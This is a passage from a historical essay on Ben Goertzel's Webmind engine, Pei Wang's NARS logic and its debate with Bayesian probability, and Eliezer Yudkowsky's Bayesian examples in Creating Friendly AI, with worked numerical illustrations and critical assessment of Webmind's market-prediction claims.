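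Yudkowsky himself pointed out that a mind can master a subject without a special sense for it. Garry Kasparov, he wrote, has no chess cortex, but he has a visual cortex and "extremely powerful concepts" about what he sees. Language models seem to be in much the same position with code, and Yudkowsky might have taken Kasparov's example as a reason to expect this.

His suggestion of running code to find out what it does has lasted better. Coding agents routinely run their programs, read the error messages and try again. They do this as a deliberate step, with ordinary software tools, rather than through a sense. They need to, because their programs are as crystalline as anyone else's, and one wrong character can still stop a program from working. Companies also train models by rewarding them when their code passes tests.

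## Neural-network mathematics inside Webmind

Yudkowsky's design stayed on paper, but Goertzel's company spent more than three years turning a design into software. Webmind took a good deal from neural networks and machine learning generally, but it mostly used the arithmetic for running a neural network and little of the arithmetic for training one.

### Nodes, links, stimuli and wanderers

In the psynet model, the agents that make up a mind create new agents to record the patterns they find in one another. Goertzel based his account of how attention moves between agents on the philosopher Charles S. Peirce, who wrote that the mind's only law is that ideas spread, affecting related ideas and losing intensity as they go.

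Goertzel (2001), in *The Webmind AI Engine*, divided the software's agents into four kinds:

- Nodes stand for whole things, such as a text, a series of prices, a concept or a procedure.
- Links stand for relationships between nodes, such as similarity.
- Stimuli carry attention from one node to another.
- Wanderers move around among the nodes and build new links.

Programmers specialised these into about 100 types of node and a dozen types of link. They all ran on a shared base, which the company called the Mind OS because it did for the agents roughly what an operating system does for ordinary programs. It delivered their messages, scheduled their processor time and let one network of nodes extend across several computers.

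The psynet model also explains why Webmind had to forget and to reason. Agents that keep creating agents will fill any memory, so the system had to delete the less useful ones. It might keep "birds fly" and delete the particular birds it had read about. If it later needed to know whether birds can fall, it would have no examples to check and would have to infer the answer from "birds fly" and "flying things can fall". It made such inferences using an uncertain logic based on Wang's NARS.

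A Webmind node was much larger than a neuron. *Webmind's Digital Environment*, a manuscript by Ben Goertzel and his father Ted, a sociologist, compares it very roughly to a group of neurons. The Goertzels thought that neural networks and rule-based programs were both important advances but that neither had achieved true intelligence, partly because of the theories and partly because of the hardware. In a paper for the company, Ben Goertzel wrote that Webmind had "some neural-nettish features" but was not a neural network in the traditional sense. He thought an efficient program for ordinary processors, which do one thing at a time, had to differ from the brain in many ways.

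### One round of activation spreading

Each node has an activation, a number that shows how active it currently is. Goertzel wrote that Webmind spread activation by "a variant on familiar neural network mathematics". The rule and numbers below are invented to illustrate the idea.

Suppose that Webmind has just read a news story about a bank, and that it has only three nodes, *bank*, *loan* and *river*, with activations of 1.0, 0.2 and 0. A link of strength 0.6 joins *bank* and *loan*, and a link of strength 0.1 joins *bank* and *river*. In each round, a node keeps half of its activation and adds whatever arrives along its links, which is each neighbour's activation multiplied by the strength of the link:

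- *bank*: 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.62
- *loan*: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.70
- *river*: 0.5 × 0 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10

*Loan* is now the most active node, even if the story never mentioned a loan. The units of a neural network compute the same kind of sum.

Another process then calculated each node's importance, which determined how much processor time it got. The formula combined the node's activation, how useful recent work on it had been, and other factors. If importance depended on activation alone, *loan* would get 0.70 / 1.42, or 49% of the time, *bank* would get 44% and *river* 7%. If recent work on *loan* had produced nothing useful, its share would fall. The method suited this job because a system with millions of nodes can't work on all of them, and a quick calculation can pick out those likely to be useful.

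Goertzel noticed a difficulty that ordinary neural networks don't have. Webmind had several types of links, which got their strengths in different ways, and the spreading had to give each type fair weight. A strength of 0.6 might mean that two words are fairly similar or that two events often coincide, and there is no obvious reason why adding such strengths should give a meaningful result.

### Where the links came from

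Wanderers built many of the links by picking two nodes and comparing the nodes' existing links. Suppose *cat* has links to *pet*, *fur* and *whiskers*, and *dog* has links to *pet*, *fur* and *bark*. They share two of the four linked nodes, so a wanderer might join them with a similarity link of strength 0.5. A million nodes make about 500 billion pairs, far too many to try, so links that recorded loose associations guided the wanderers towards pairs more likely to be related.

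Other links recorded that two things had happened close together in time. Goertzel compared these to Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who suggested in 1949 that when one brain cell repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection between them gets stronger. In a simple version, the increase in a link's strength is the product of the two units' activities and a small learning rate. If the rate is 0.1 and the activities are 1.0 and 0.7, the link gets stronger by 0.1 × 1.0 × 0.7 = 0.07. In Webmind, if reports of trouble at Asian banks kept appearing just before falls in the stock market, the link between the two would get stronger.

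Hebbian learning needs no teacher because it only records what occurs together. For the same reason, it has no way to detect its errors. It will keep strengthening a link between umbrellas and car accidents, since both are more common in the rain, even if the link makes the system's predictions worse.

Backpropagation, by contrast, changes the weights to correct an error in the output. In the round of spreading above, the strengths stayed at 0.6 and 0.1, and there were no target values to compare the activations with.

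| Process | What it changes | What guides the change | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation spreading | How active each node is | The activity of its neighbours | Deciding what to think about |
| Hebbian-style linking | The strength of links | Events that occur close together | Recording associations |
| Breeding procedures | Small programs | How well they serve a goal | Learning how to do things |
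| Backpropagation | The weights of a network | The error in its output | Making the output more accurate |

Webmind had no general method for tracing a mistake back through the network to the links that caused it. Its assignment of credit process rewarded procedures that had been useful for important goals. But a good procedure can fail because of a bad link several steps earlier, and rewarding or not rewarding the procedure doesn't identify that link. Backpropagation deals with this problem by calculating how much each weight contributed to the error.

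### Breeding procedures

Goertzel called a procedure a schema. A schema could be a way of acting, such as copying a file, or a way of thinking. To learn new ones, Webmind was supposed to go through these steps:

1. Find an important goal that it was failing to achieve in some situation.
2. Use reasoning to estimate how well its existing schemas would serve that goal.
3. Make random new schemas out of pieces that had served similar goals.
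4. Choose pairs of promising schemas, cross them, and mutate the results.

For example, one schema might find a file, open it and read the first line, while another finds the newest file and copies it. Crossing them could give a schema that finds the newest file, opens it and reads the first line. A mutation might change "first" to "last".

Goertzel described this as something like genetic programming, an established method for evolving programs, combined with reasoning. Most random programs are useless, and running each one takes time, so it helps if reasoning can reject the hopeless ones in advance.

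Even so, learning schemas took more computing power than anything else in the system. Goertzel hoped to spread the work across thousands or even millions of ordinary computers over the internet, through a companion program called Webworld. His plan for reaching superintelligence depended on schema learning, because he regarded self-improvement as a special case of it, with Webmind itself as one very big schema.

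Goertzel wanted to teach the machine programming first, and have it rewrite itself only once it was a good software engineer. He understood Yudkowsky to want self-modification much earlier, as the best way to reach a fairly intelligent AI. Goertzel wasn't sure this was wrong, but after a lot of thought he had not found a good way to do it.

Some people complained that Webmind was too symbolic and wanted something more like a neural network. Goertzel answered that it already contained one, more or less. Some schemas were networks of Boolean operators, such as AND and OR, that fed into one another. These networks changed through Hebbian learning and evolution. An evolving neural network would use threshold units instead of logical operators, which he considered "a fairly insubstantial difference".

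He was right about thresholds. A unit that adds two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and switches on when the total reaches 1.5 computes AND. But AND units and threshold units make learning difficult in the same way. If you raise the weight on one input from 1 to 1.1, the output stays the same for every combination of inputs. If you raise it to 1.5, the unit switches on with that input alone. Backpropagation works only if small changes in the weights produce small changes in the error, so it can't work with either an AND or a sharp threshold. It works with units whose output changes smoothly, and choosing those would have made a large difference.

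### Teaching the system to talk

The team first tried to have Webmind learn language by extracting patterns from texts. This "didn't work very well", Goertzel wrote, so the team turned to databases of explicit rules written by linguists. He considered this acceptable only if the system could then adapt the rules through its own learning. By 2001 the team was also preparing sets of language examples paired with the right answers, for use in supervised learning.

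The approach the team abandoned was the closest Webmind came to a modern language model. It probably could not have worked well at the time. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, learned from about 40 gigabytes of text and needed a network architecture that nobody had invented in 1999. Rules from linguists were reasonable to try, even though learning from text eventually worked better.

Goertzel also wanted the system to connect words with its own experience. His team designed a "Baby Webmind" whose environment would be files and directories, where people could talk to it in a chat window and press buttons to reward or punish it. Its main goal was to be happy, and its happiness went up when the people talking to it were happy, when it discovered something interesting, and when somebody pressed the reward button. It might understand moving to a new house by analogy with moving a file to another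 directory, and eating by analogy with taking in a text and breaking it into parts.

The reward button resembles the later practice of training chatbots with people's ratings. Those ratings adjust a network that has already learned to write, whereas Baby Webmind would also have had to learn what words meant. The team had not got this part of the system working when the company closed.

### Many processes, one set of nodes

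Goertzel did not expect any one of these processes to be intelligent. If Webmind reads several stories about failing banks in Asia, activation spreading makes *loan* and *currency* active. A process that looks for loose associations connects them with *stock market*. Reasoning works out which of these connections follow from the system's other knowledge. Another process merges *bank* and *Asia* into a new concept, which the system keeps if it proves useful.

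All these processes read and changed the same nodes and links, so each could use what the others had produced. Activation spreading could steer reasoning away from irrelevant concepts, and reasoning could help determine which associations were true. Goertzel also thought that the best way to build an ability by itself was often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole mind, so an excellent neural network for one task might be of little use in Webmind.

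Webmind used neural-network methods as components that generated suggestions with little computation, and other processes checked those suggestions. Some later programs divide the work in a similar way. In AlphaGo, for instance, neural networks suggested moves for a search procedure to examine. AlphaGo's developers could measure how often the combined system won at Go and improve it accordingly, whereas Webmind's developers had to get dozens of processes running together before they could find out whether the combination was any good.

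### Version 0.5

At its peak, the Webmind project had 50 scientists and engineers on four continents. Version 0.5 had millions of nodes and billions of links, but it used so much time and memory that the team could not fully test its core code. Goertzel acknowledged that they had been unable to test all the processes in realistic situations "or in interesting combinations". The central idea, that intelligence would emerge from the combination of these processes, therefore went largely untested.

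The slowness also delayed the tuning of the system's hundreds of parameters, because automatic tuning needs many tests and each test took too long. The parameters affected one another in ways that were hard to sort out. The team also had to tune and debug the system at the same time, so a bad result could come from either a wrong setting or a programming error.

The network of *bank*, *loan* and *river* shows how sensitive such a system can be to a single parameter. Its activations add up to 1.2 at the start. If each node keeps 50% of its activation in every round, the total after 20 rounds is about 10. If each node keeps 30%, the total falls to about 0.2. Whether activation grows or fades therefore depends on this setting, and the right value depends on the strengths of the links, which other processes keep changing. If a team has 300 parameters and needs a day to test a new value for one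 of them, testing one new value for each will take most of a year, and by then the earlier results may be out of date.

Webmind's hundreds of parameters could be harder to set than a neural network's million weights, because Webmind lacked a single measure of error and a smooth relationship between each parameter and the output. A neural network has both, so one backward pass can compute which way to change every weight to reduce the error, with not much more computation than running the network once.

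Goertzel admitted that the number of parameters worried him. His answer was to tune each module separately and use those values as a starting point for the whole system. In the special cases the team had seen so far, settings that suited a module by itself were usually at least acceptable when it worked with others, which gave some reason for hope.

In *Cognitive Bioscience*, a June 2001 appeal for investors in a new company, Goertzel (2001) blamed the speed problem on the Java framework in which the agents ran. Java had not improved as quickly as the company had expected. One of the Brazilian engineers had already rewritten the most critical thought processes in about 5,000 lines of C, a faster language. Three people had then spent two months on a new version of the whole design, which Goertzel estimated was a third finished.

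Java was probably only part of the problem. Webmind had many kinds of agents doing different things, which is hard to speed up on any computer. Goertzel had once used a Cray supercomputer whose processors all had to do the same thing at the same time. Goertzel and Goertzel call this "great for doing math, but not so great for doing mind". Graphics chips, which suit neural networks well, work in much the same way and would have suited a hundred types of node much less.

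Goertzel's estimates didn't get more cautious as the problems became clearer. In what appears to be the earlier version of his essay on the engine, he estimated that the engine would take 18 to 24 months to finish. In the version he revised about two months after the company closed, he estimated 9 to 24 months, although by then he was no longer sure whether the team would adapt the old code or start again.

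Goertzel did notice that the work had changed. In both versions he wrote that "analogies to the human mind/brain are playing less and less of a role", while the realities of computer hardware and of machine learning's testing and training procedures were becoming more important. He took this as a sign of maturity. He thought the analogies had given the team the right general picture, and now it could build the system in whatever way suited computers. It seems more likely that the team had run into the standard machine-learning problem of finding good values for many adjustable quantities. The general picture gave them very little help with that.

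### Predicting the markets

The company made its most impressive claims about finance. It first gave its software the standard numerical indicators that traders use, and then added indicators taken from the news, such as how relevant a certain concept was to that day's stories. Goertzel reported these results from the company's own tests, with the profits coming from a year of simulated trades:

| Market | Correct direction without text | Correct direction with text | Profit without text | Profit with text |
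|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones | 63.5% | 90.0% | 63.8% | 172.3% |
| Eurodollar futures | 53.5% | 81.3% | 22.9% | 134.4% |
| Yen futures | 59.0% | 83.3% | 35.4% | 118.3% |
| US Treasury bond futures | 53.7% | 68.2% | 7.8% | 95.8% |
| Cocoa futures | 60.9% | 82.5% | 19.9% | 30.6% |

In the trade press, Rogers reported the company's claim that adding text had raised profits by between 300% and more than 1,100%. The increases in the table range from 54% for cocoa to 1,128% for bonds, and three of the five are below 300%, though the two sets of figures may come from different tests.

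These results are too good to believe. A company that could predict the direction of the Dow on nine days out of ten could have made enough money by trading to do without investors. The most likely explanation is that the company chose its rules and concepts partly by how well they fitted the days on which it then tested them. If you test 10,000 worthless concepts on 250 trading days, each has about one chance in a thousand of predicting the market correctly on at least 60% of those days, so about ten will do so by luck. Combining those ten can produce a spectacular record that has no value for predicting next year's market. Testing the concepts on data that wasn't used to select them would show whether they had succeeded by luck.

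Better evidence may have existed by June 2001, when Goertzel mentioned 11 months of predictions made in real time with imaginary money. He called the technology excellent but gave no figures. The company had found it almost impossible to sell, even though its chief executive was a former head of foreign exchange at a major Swiss bank. Goertzel blamed the many frauds and self-deceived geniuses already offering to predict the markets. That explanation is fair, but buyers also had good reason to doubt the numbers.

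The company then moved into sorting text. It first tried to pick out the best posts on financial message boards by choosing those that helped to predict prices. Goertzel explained that this worked badly because a hundred messages saying "Microsoft sucks" might predict a fall in the share price, but nobody wants to read them. A later product, the Webmind Classification System, sorted documents into categories. Goertzel put its accuracy at 98%, against 40–60% for competing products, but didn't say which documents these figures were based on. It had a few customers, including a firm that summarised what people on the internet were saying about particular companies.

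Neither product contained the whole engine, which was too slow. The company built its market predictor as a simpler, separate system, and its classifier combined pieces of the engine's code with other methods. The engine itself could work out relationships between words and export them as a kind of thesaurus, which lighter programs used for searching and sorting. Both products were programs for single tasks, so their results are little evidence of whether a mind would emerge from the whole engine.

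Goertzel next planned a business that would analyse data about genes and proteins, using a version of the same technology. He thought molecular biology would suit a young AI because it offers plenty of varied data, most of which requires no human common sense. Like Yudkowsky in 2002, he did not want to start with program code, in his case because it consists mainly of processes rather than data.

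### Attention as money, and language models as parts

Goertzel kept activation spreading in his later designs but changed how it worked. *Economic Attention Networks*, a paper he wrote with Ikle’, Pitt and colleagues, describes a method that resembles activation spreading in some neural networks, except that each item has two values. Short-term importance governs how much processor time an item gets, and long-term importance governs whether it stays in memory. Separating them is useful because they can differ a lot. For example, you need a hotel room number badly for one night and never again, while you rarely think about your blood type but shouldn't forget it.

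The method also treats attention somewhat like money. An item that gives attention to its neighbours has less left for itself, and the system controls the total supply. This prevents the runaway growth in the three-node example, where *bank* passed activation to *loan* and still kept half of its own. But the method still determines only what the system should think about and remember, and doesn't train it to give better answers.

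Goertzel gave trained networks a larger role in his designs as they improved. Around 2011 he and his colleagues were working on connecting OpenCog, the open-source successor to Novamente, to a deep network for vision. In 2023 he argued that language models would not reach human-level general intelligence by themselves, but could be valuable parts of a system that did.

By 2025 his main project was OpenCog Hyperon, in which language models, logical reasoning and evolved programs work on a shared store of knowledge. The plan is recognisably Webmind's, but the components are much better. People connected with the project have also tried predictive coding as an alternative to backpropagation for training networks. In predictive coding, each layer corrects its own local errors.

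Language models can give Hyperon much of what Webmind lacked, including fluent English and a huge stock of loose associations. They also make Hyperon's other parts harder to justify. In 2001 reasoning and language needed separate modules because no network could do either well, but the leading models of 2026 do both. The logic and evolved programs in Goertzel's design now need to add something that a larger or better-trained network would not have learned.

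## The place of Bayesian probability in the designs

Neither Goertzel nor Yudkowsky used probability much in the way that machine learning researchers did, although Yudkowsky wrote a good deal about Bayes' rule in 2001 and later called himself a Bayesian. The reasoning module in Goertzel's Webmind attached numbers to its beliefs but, by design, did not treat them as probabilities. The logic that Goertzel still wants to combine with language models goes back to that module.

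People who build AI use probability for at least three purposes:

- To estimate a model from data. A spam filter counts how often "prize" turns up in spam and in other mail, and the counts supply the 50% and 5% that go into Bayes' rule.
- To reason with uncertain statements. If most birds fly and most flying animals eat insects, a program can work out how strongly to believe that birds eat insects, wherever its starting numbers came from.
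- To set a standard for rational belief. A mind can come close to the standard or fall far short of it without ever calculating a probability.

One argument for the standard is that people who break the laws of probability defeat themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* counts this argument among the two main features of the Bayesian view. Suppose someone is 60% sure that it will rain and also 60% sure that it won't. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend $1.20 and get back one dollar, whatever the weather.

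Both designers were mainly interested in reasoning and in the standard. Webmind Inc. estimated models from data mostly in its products. In a curriculum vitae from about 2002, Goertzel describes the company's document classifier as combining standard machine learning methods with new ways of turning documents into numbers. The engine that was supposed to become a mind used Wang's logic for reasoning.

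### Two numbers for every belief

Wang's doctoral thesis at Indiana University, *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System* (1995), presented NARS. His principal advisor was Hofstadter, the designer of Copycat. Wang later became Webmind's first paid employee and its director of research. Goertzel credits him with one of the two definitions of intelligence that guided the project, the ability to work and adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources.

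Wang considered this shortage the normal condition of any mind. Memory and computing power are limited, questions come up at any time and have deadlines, and new information may contradict what the system already believes. Such a system can't collect all the relevant data or look for the best possible answer, so it can only give the answer that its experience supports best in the time it has.

Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, explained why such a system needs two numbers for each belief. A program that has seen one crow, which was black, and a program that has seen 10,000 crows, all black, have both found that 100% of crows are black. But the program with one crow should change its mind much more easily. NARS therefore records a frequency and a confidence:

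f = w⁺ / w

c = w / (w + k)

Here w⁺ is the amount of evidence for the statement, w is the total amount of evidence, and k is a constant, usually 1. Confidence is the ratio of the evidence the system has now to the evidence it will have after k more observations. Observing a single crow gives a confidence of 1/2 when k is 1, because the next crow will double the evidence. Confidence never reaches 1 for anything learned from experience.

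Suppose that one program has seen 10 crows, 9 of them black, and another has seen 100 crows, 90 of them black. The table gives Wang's numbers with k = 1, followed by a Bayesian treatment of the same crows:

| | 9 black out of 10 | 90 black out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Confidence | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | 100/101 ≈ 0.99 |
| Possible frequency after one more crow | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.89 to 0.90 |
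| Wang's expectation for the next crow | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Bayesian estimate for the next crow | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Spread of the Bayesian's belief about the proportion | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Wang's expectation is the number the system would bet on. It moves the frequency towards 1/2 when there is little evidence:

e = (w⁺ + k/2) / (w + k)

The Bayesian in the table starts by treating every proportion of black crows as equally likely. After seeing *b* black crows out of *n*, they give the next crow a probability of (*b* + 1) / (*n* + 2) of being black, which is 10/12 for the small sample and 91/102 for the large one. Wang's formula for the expectation becomes the same if k is 2 instead of 1. With k = 1, it gives the same result as a Bayesian would get by starting with a different, equally standard assumption.

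Wang pointed out this resemblance himself and showed that his range of possible frequencies matches a result by the statistician Peter Walley. He insisted that the numbers meant something different, because NARS does not assume a true proportion of black crows for its estimates to approach. But for simple counting, the two approaches lead to nearly the same beliefs.

NARS also combines beliefs by adding their evidence. If one belief rests on 9 black crows out of 10 and another on 3 out of 4, the revised belief rests on 12 out of 14, with a frequency of 0.86 and a confidence of 0.93. This works only if no crow appears in both samples. When NARS detects an overlap, it keeps the belief with the higher confidence and ignores the other.

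A confidence of 0.9 means that the system believes a statement as firmly as if it had nine pieces of evidence, whether or not anyone has collected them. People could therefore type in beliefs directly. In KNOW, a language that Webmind's developers created for entering knowledge, the sentence "John gives the book to Mary" carried the numbers 1.0 and 0.9. If these were a frequency and a confidence, the system was to believe the sentence as if it had nine pieces of evidence and all nine supported it. Someone had chosen these numbers, so the system was reasoning with uncertain statements rather than estimating anything from data.

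Wang's *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* (2021) still presents NARS as one system that both reasons and learns. NARS learns in the sense that new evidence changes its beliefs. But people wrote the formulas it uses to draw conclusions, and it doesn't adjust them to reduce its errors the way a neural network adjusts its weights.

### Wang against the Bayesians

Wang's main complaint about Bayes' rule was that it can't handle everything a mind has to learn. Wang (2013), in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, a paper that went online that year but dates from a 1993 conference, listed three conditions that new evidence has to meet before a program can use the rule to revise its beliefs:

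1. The evidence is a plain fact, either true or false.
2. The program already has a probability for that fact.
3. That probability is not zero.

The people who set up the program don't face these restrictions when they choose its starting probabilities. They can use surveys, hunches, or what they know about a bird named Tweety, which the program cannot represent. If they get the same information a day later, they may be unable to enter it into the program. Wang thought that a system should be able to learn later anything that people can put into it at the start.

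Another method, Jeffrey's rule, allows the evidence to be uncertain. Suppose a program assigns a 20% chance to rain last night, and then gets new evidence that puts the chance at 70%. Under Jeffrey's rule, the program replaces the 20% with 70% and adjusts its other probabilities to fit. Wang called this updating. He wanted revision instead, which combines the two estimates, weighting each in proportion to the evidence behind it. A program that stores only the number 20% can't do this, because it has no record of how much evidence the number was based on.

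Wang also rejected the idea of attaching a probability to each probability. If the first number is uncertain enough to need a second, the second may need a third, and so on. Confidence avoids this because its current value is enough to calculate how much the next observation will change it. In a later journal article, *The limitation of Bayesianism* (Wang, 2004), he repeated the central argument that one probability per belief is not enough for a system that has to revise its beliefs.

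Bayesians have good answers to some of these criticisms. The Bayesian in the table keeps a probability for each possible proportion, which preserves the difference between seeing 10 crows and seeing 100. Goertzel's colleagues and Wang were right that many programs of the time stored just one number per statement, but the programmers chose that design, and Bayesian probability didn't require it.

Bayesians can also handle uncertain evidence by treating the report itself, rather than its content, as a fact. Suppose the 70% came from a neighbor. The program can treat it as certain that the neighbor said "70%" and estimate how much more likely the neighbor was to say this if it rained than if it didn't. If the remark was four times as likely, the program multiplies the odds of rain by four. A starting probability of 20% becomes 50%, and one of 50% becomes 80%, so the result still depends on the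 earlier belief. Wang discussed methods of this type and classed them with Jeffrey's rule as mere updating, which seems to be a mistake.

Many Bayesians don't believe in true proportions either. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, the best-known advocate of this view, argued in *Probability Theory as Logic* that probabilities express logical inferences about individual cases and need not correspond to any physical tendency. A Bayesian of this kind can assign a probability to the next crow being black without assuming that some fixed proportion of crows is black.

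The objection about new concepts is harder to answer. Bayes' rule redistributes probability among hypotheses that somebody has already listed. If a program needs a concept that isn't on the list, the rule doesn't supply the concept or its prior probability. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical design from 2000, avoids this problem by listing every computable hypothesis in advance, but no real computer could run it.

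The amount of computation is also a problem. A program with 30 yes-or-no statements has 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations of true and false to consider. Researchers reduce the number by assuming that most statements don't directly affect each other, as in a Bayesian network. Wang's solution was to judge each statement on its own evidence, without trying to make all the beliefs consistent. He did require the expectations for a statement and its negation to add up to 1, so NARS would not buy both of the rain tickets above. But it could still accept similar losing bets spread across several related statements. This may be a reasonable compromise for a program with limited time, though Wang was too quick to conclude that Bayesians could not revise their beliefs at all.

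### From NARS to Probabilistic Term Logic

Goertzel went back towards probability soon after Webmind Inc. closed. His curriculum vitae from about 2002 lists a system called Probabilistic Term Logic and a paper about it in preparation with Jeff Pressing, who had worked with him on predicting the markets, and others. Term logic is logic in Aristotle's style, which connects statements such as "crows are black" through the terms they share. NARS is also a term logic.

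The system later became Probabilistic Logic Networks. According to *Probabilistic Logic Networks* (Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues, 2008), it began as a collaboration with Wang to create a probabilistic version of NARS. It kept much of NARS. In the simplest version, each statement still has two numbers, now called strength and weight of evidence, and the weight is calculated with Wang's formula for confidence. But the strength is now a probability, and the inference rules are meant to agree with probability theory wherever the calculation is practical.

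An invented example shows the difference. In a certain park, 90% of the birds fly and 80% of the flying animals eat insects. What proportion of the birds eat insects? The probabilistic rule also needs to know how common flying and insect-eating are among all the animals in the park. Suppose that half of the animals fly and 60% eat insects:

1. The flying insect-eaters make up 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of all the animals.
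2. The other 20% must be among the half that don't fly, so 40% of the animals that don't fly eat insects.
3. If being a bird makes no further difference, the answer for birds is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 76%.

In the 2001 version of NARS, the rule for the same inference divides the product of the two frequencies by f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂, which gives 0.72 / 0.98 ≈ 0.73. The rule does not use how common flying and insect-eating are in the park. Its result is only roughly comparable with the probabilistic one, because Wang's frequency counts the properties that two terms share as well as the things they both apply to. The probabilistic rule uses more information, but it needs that information and depends on the assumption in step 3, which could fail if, for example, some flightless birds were particularly fond of insects.

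The two systems also differ in how they generalise from examples. If ravens are birds and ravens are black, NARS uses a rule separate from its deduction rule to conclude that birds are black, with a confidence of at most 1/2 because ravens count as one piece of evidence. Goertzel and his colleagues instead used Bayes' rule to convert "ravens are birds" into a statement about how many birds are ravens, and then applied the ordinary rule of deduction.

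Goertzel and colleagues preferred probability mainly because of its record in practice and a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox. Cox assumed that a single number measures how plausible a statement is, and that these numbers behave sensibly. For instance, a statement's plausibility determines that of its negation, and the order in which you learn the same facts makes no difference. He showed that any such measure must be ordinary probability, perhaps on a different scale.

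This is less decisive against NARS than it sounds, because Wang had denied that one number was enough. The theorem also doesn't determine which probabilities to start with, or guarantee that anyone can calculate with them in time. Goertzel and his colleagues seem to have recognised these limits. They called themselves "avid probabilists" but distanced themselves from the most committed Bayesians, who in their view replaced the arbitrary assumptions of traditional statistics with arbitrary starting probabilities. They accepted Wang's point that standard Bayesian methods deal badly with confidence, and they were willing to use rules of thumb where probability theory gave no practical answer. They gave these reasons in 2008, so Goertzel and Pressing may have had somewhat different ones six or seven years earlier.

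Rules of inference don't determine which inference a program should try next. A system with 10,000 statements has about 50 million pairs to combine, and every conclusion adds more. Goertzel and his colleagues found that the number of possible lines of reasoning grew "unacceptably fast" and that uncertainty made this worse, because fewer of them could be ruled out. They called this problem by far the hardest part of building the system, and they relied on methods from outside probability theory to deal with it. The logic was intended as the core of a general mind, but the demonstrations by 2008 were small. It had been used to combine statements from different biomedical abstracts into new conclusions and to learn to play fetch in a simulated world.

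Goertzel thought a design could use probability without rejecting neural networks. Another paper he was preparing around 2002, "Hebbian Logic", was meant to show how probabilistic logic could emerge from a neural network's learning rules. *PLN and NARS* (2024) is more critical, claiming that language models fail at logical reasoning in "glaring and well-documented ways". That criticism is out of date, because language models can now prove new theorems.

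### Bayes' rule in *Creating Friendly AI*

While Goertzel was moving away from Wang's system, Yudkowsky was using Bayes' rule in *Creating Friendly AI* to work out how a benevolent AI should learn from its programmers and from its own failures.

In the example about programmers, a young AI thinks there is only a 10% chance that curiosity leads to discoveries. The programmers know better and type in "curiosity leads to discoveries". The AI assumes that they would say this 90% of the time if it were true, and once in 10,000 times if it were false. Yudkowsky imagines 100,000 equally likely worlds:

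- Curiosity works in 10,000 of them, and the programmers say so in 9,000.
- Curiosity doesn't work in the other 90,000, and the programmers say that it does in 9.

After reading the sentence, the AI could be in any of 9,009 worlds. Curiosity works in 9,000 of them, so the AI's belief rises from 10% to 99.9%. Yudkowsky pointed out that the result depends mainly on how rarely the programmers say something false. If they did so one time in 100, there would be 900 misleading worlds instead of 9, and the belief would reach only 91%.

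The obvious weakness is that the AI's trust in its programmers also comes from its programmers. Yudkowsky admitted this was circular but thought it was harmless up to a point, because the AI can check the programmers' record. If they say they are 99% certain but are wrong one time in five, the AI will learn to read "99%" as 80%, which is a small case of estimating a model from data. He said the other numbers came out of a hat, and he wondered whether using numerical probabilities was a good idea at all.

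In the example about failure, the AI's goal is to make a loud noise. It has watched a thunderstorm through a camera and noticed that flashes come before noises, and it can flash a monitor. It is 80% confident that flashes cause noises, and if they do, a flash should work 95% of the time. The AI flashes the monitor, and nothing happens. The flash would fail in 24 of 100 possible worlds, 4 in which the theory is true and 20 in which it is false. The AI's confidence therefore falls to 4/24, or 17%. After another failure it falls to 1%, and flashing the monitor is no longer worth the small effort.

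Yudkowsky argued that Bayes' rule will make an AI give up when it should, without anything like pain or frustration, and will also make it persist when it should. If the programmers convince it, with 98% confidence, that curiosity produces a useful result about once in a thousand attempts, it will take 8,483 failures in a row to bring that confidence down to 1%. He contrasted this with a system in which desire spreads by association. If such a system desired thunder, it would come to desire the flashes that accompany it, and would flash its monitor forever. Webmind's Hebbian-style links, which recorded that things occurred together but not why, had the same weakness.

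Yudkowsky was surprised to find no earlier work on revising beliefs in response to the success or failure of actions, and asked readers to email him if they knew what to search for. He had unknowingly reinvented part of the study of "bandit problems", a field close to machine learning. Statisticians had worked on these problems since at least 1933, when William Thompson proposed a way of choosing between two medical treatments while still learning which was better.

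Even here, Bayes' rule was mostly a standard for reasoning. Yudkowsky called it "the ultimate link" between what an AI senses and what it believes. But the same work repeats his "Law of Pragmatism" from GISAI, under which any form of thought that people can fully express in mathematics is "too simple to contribute materially to intelligence". The working parts of the mind would be messy, and the AI would regard them as approximations to the mathematical ideal. In both examples, the AI gets its hypothesis from somewhere else and uses Bayes' rule only to determine how strongly to believe it.

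The main examples of learning in the 2002 draft don't use Bayes' rule. The AI judges whether something is red by how far its color is from a typical red, and it passes a puzzle about numbers after ten right answers in a row. Bayes' rule would have been useful for the puzzle. With two options per question, ten right answers are 1,024 times as likely from an AI that has learned the concept as from one that is guessing. If the AI had a 1% chance of having learned "five" before the test, the odds afterward are about 10 to 1 in favor. But the ten answers don't show whether it learned "five" or the timing rule that Yudkowsky worried about, since either would produce them.

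### From a tool to a law

Yudkowsky fully adopted the Bayesian view only later. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that in 2001 he still saw probability theory "as a tool rather than a law". He was looking for clever techniques to add to a toolbox and did not think that intelligence had mathematical laws. This is a little hard to reconcile with "the ultimate link", but it fits the Law of Pragmatism well.

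Yudkowsky had learned from a puzzle that he was a Bayesian. A mathematician mentions that she has two children and that at least one is a boy. How likely is it that both are boys? The usual answer is 1/3, because three of the four equally likely families (boy-boy, boy-girl, girl-boy and girl-girl) include a boy, and only one of those three has two. Yudkowsky objected that a mother with one of each could equally have mentioned the girl. If she mentions the boy half of the time, the two mixed families together carry the same weight as the family with two boys, and the answer is 1/2. Someone told him that this was the Bayesian answer, and he was astonished to learn that there were non-Bayesian ones.

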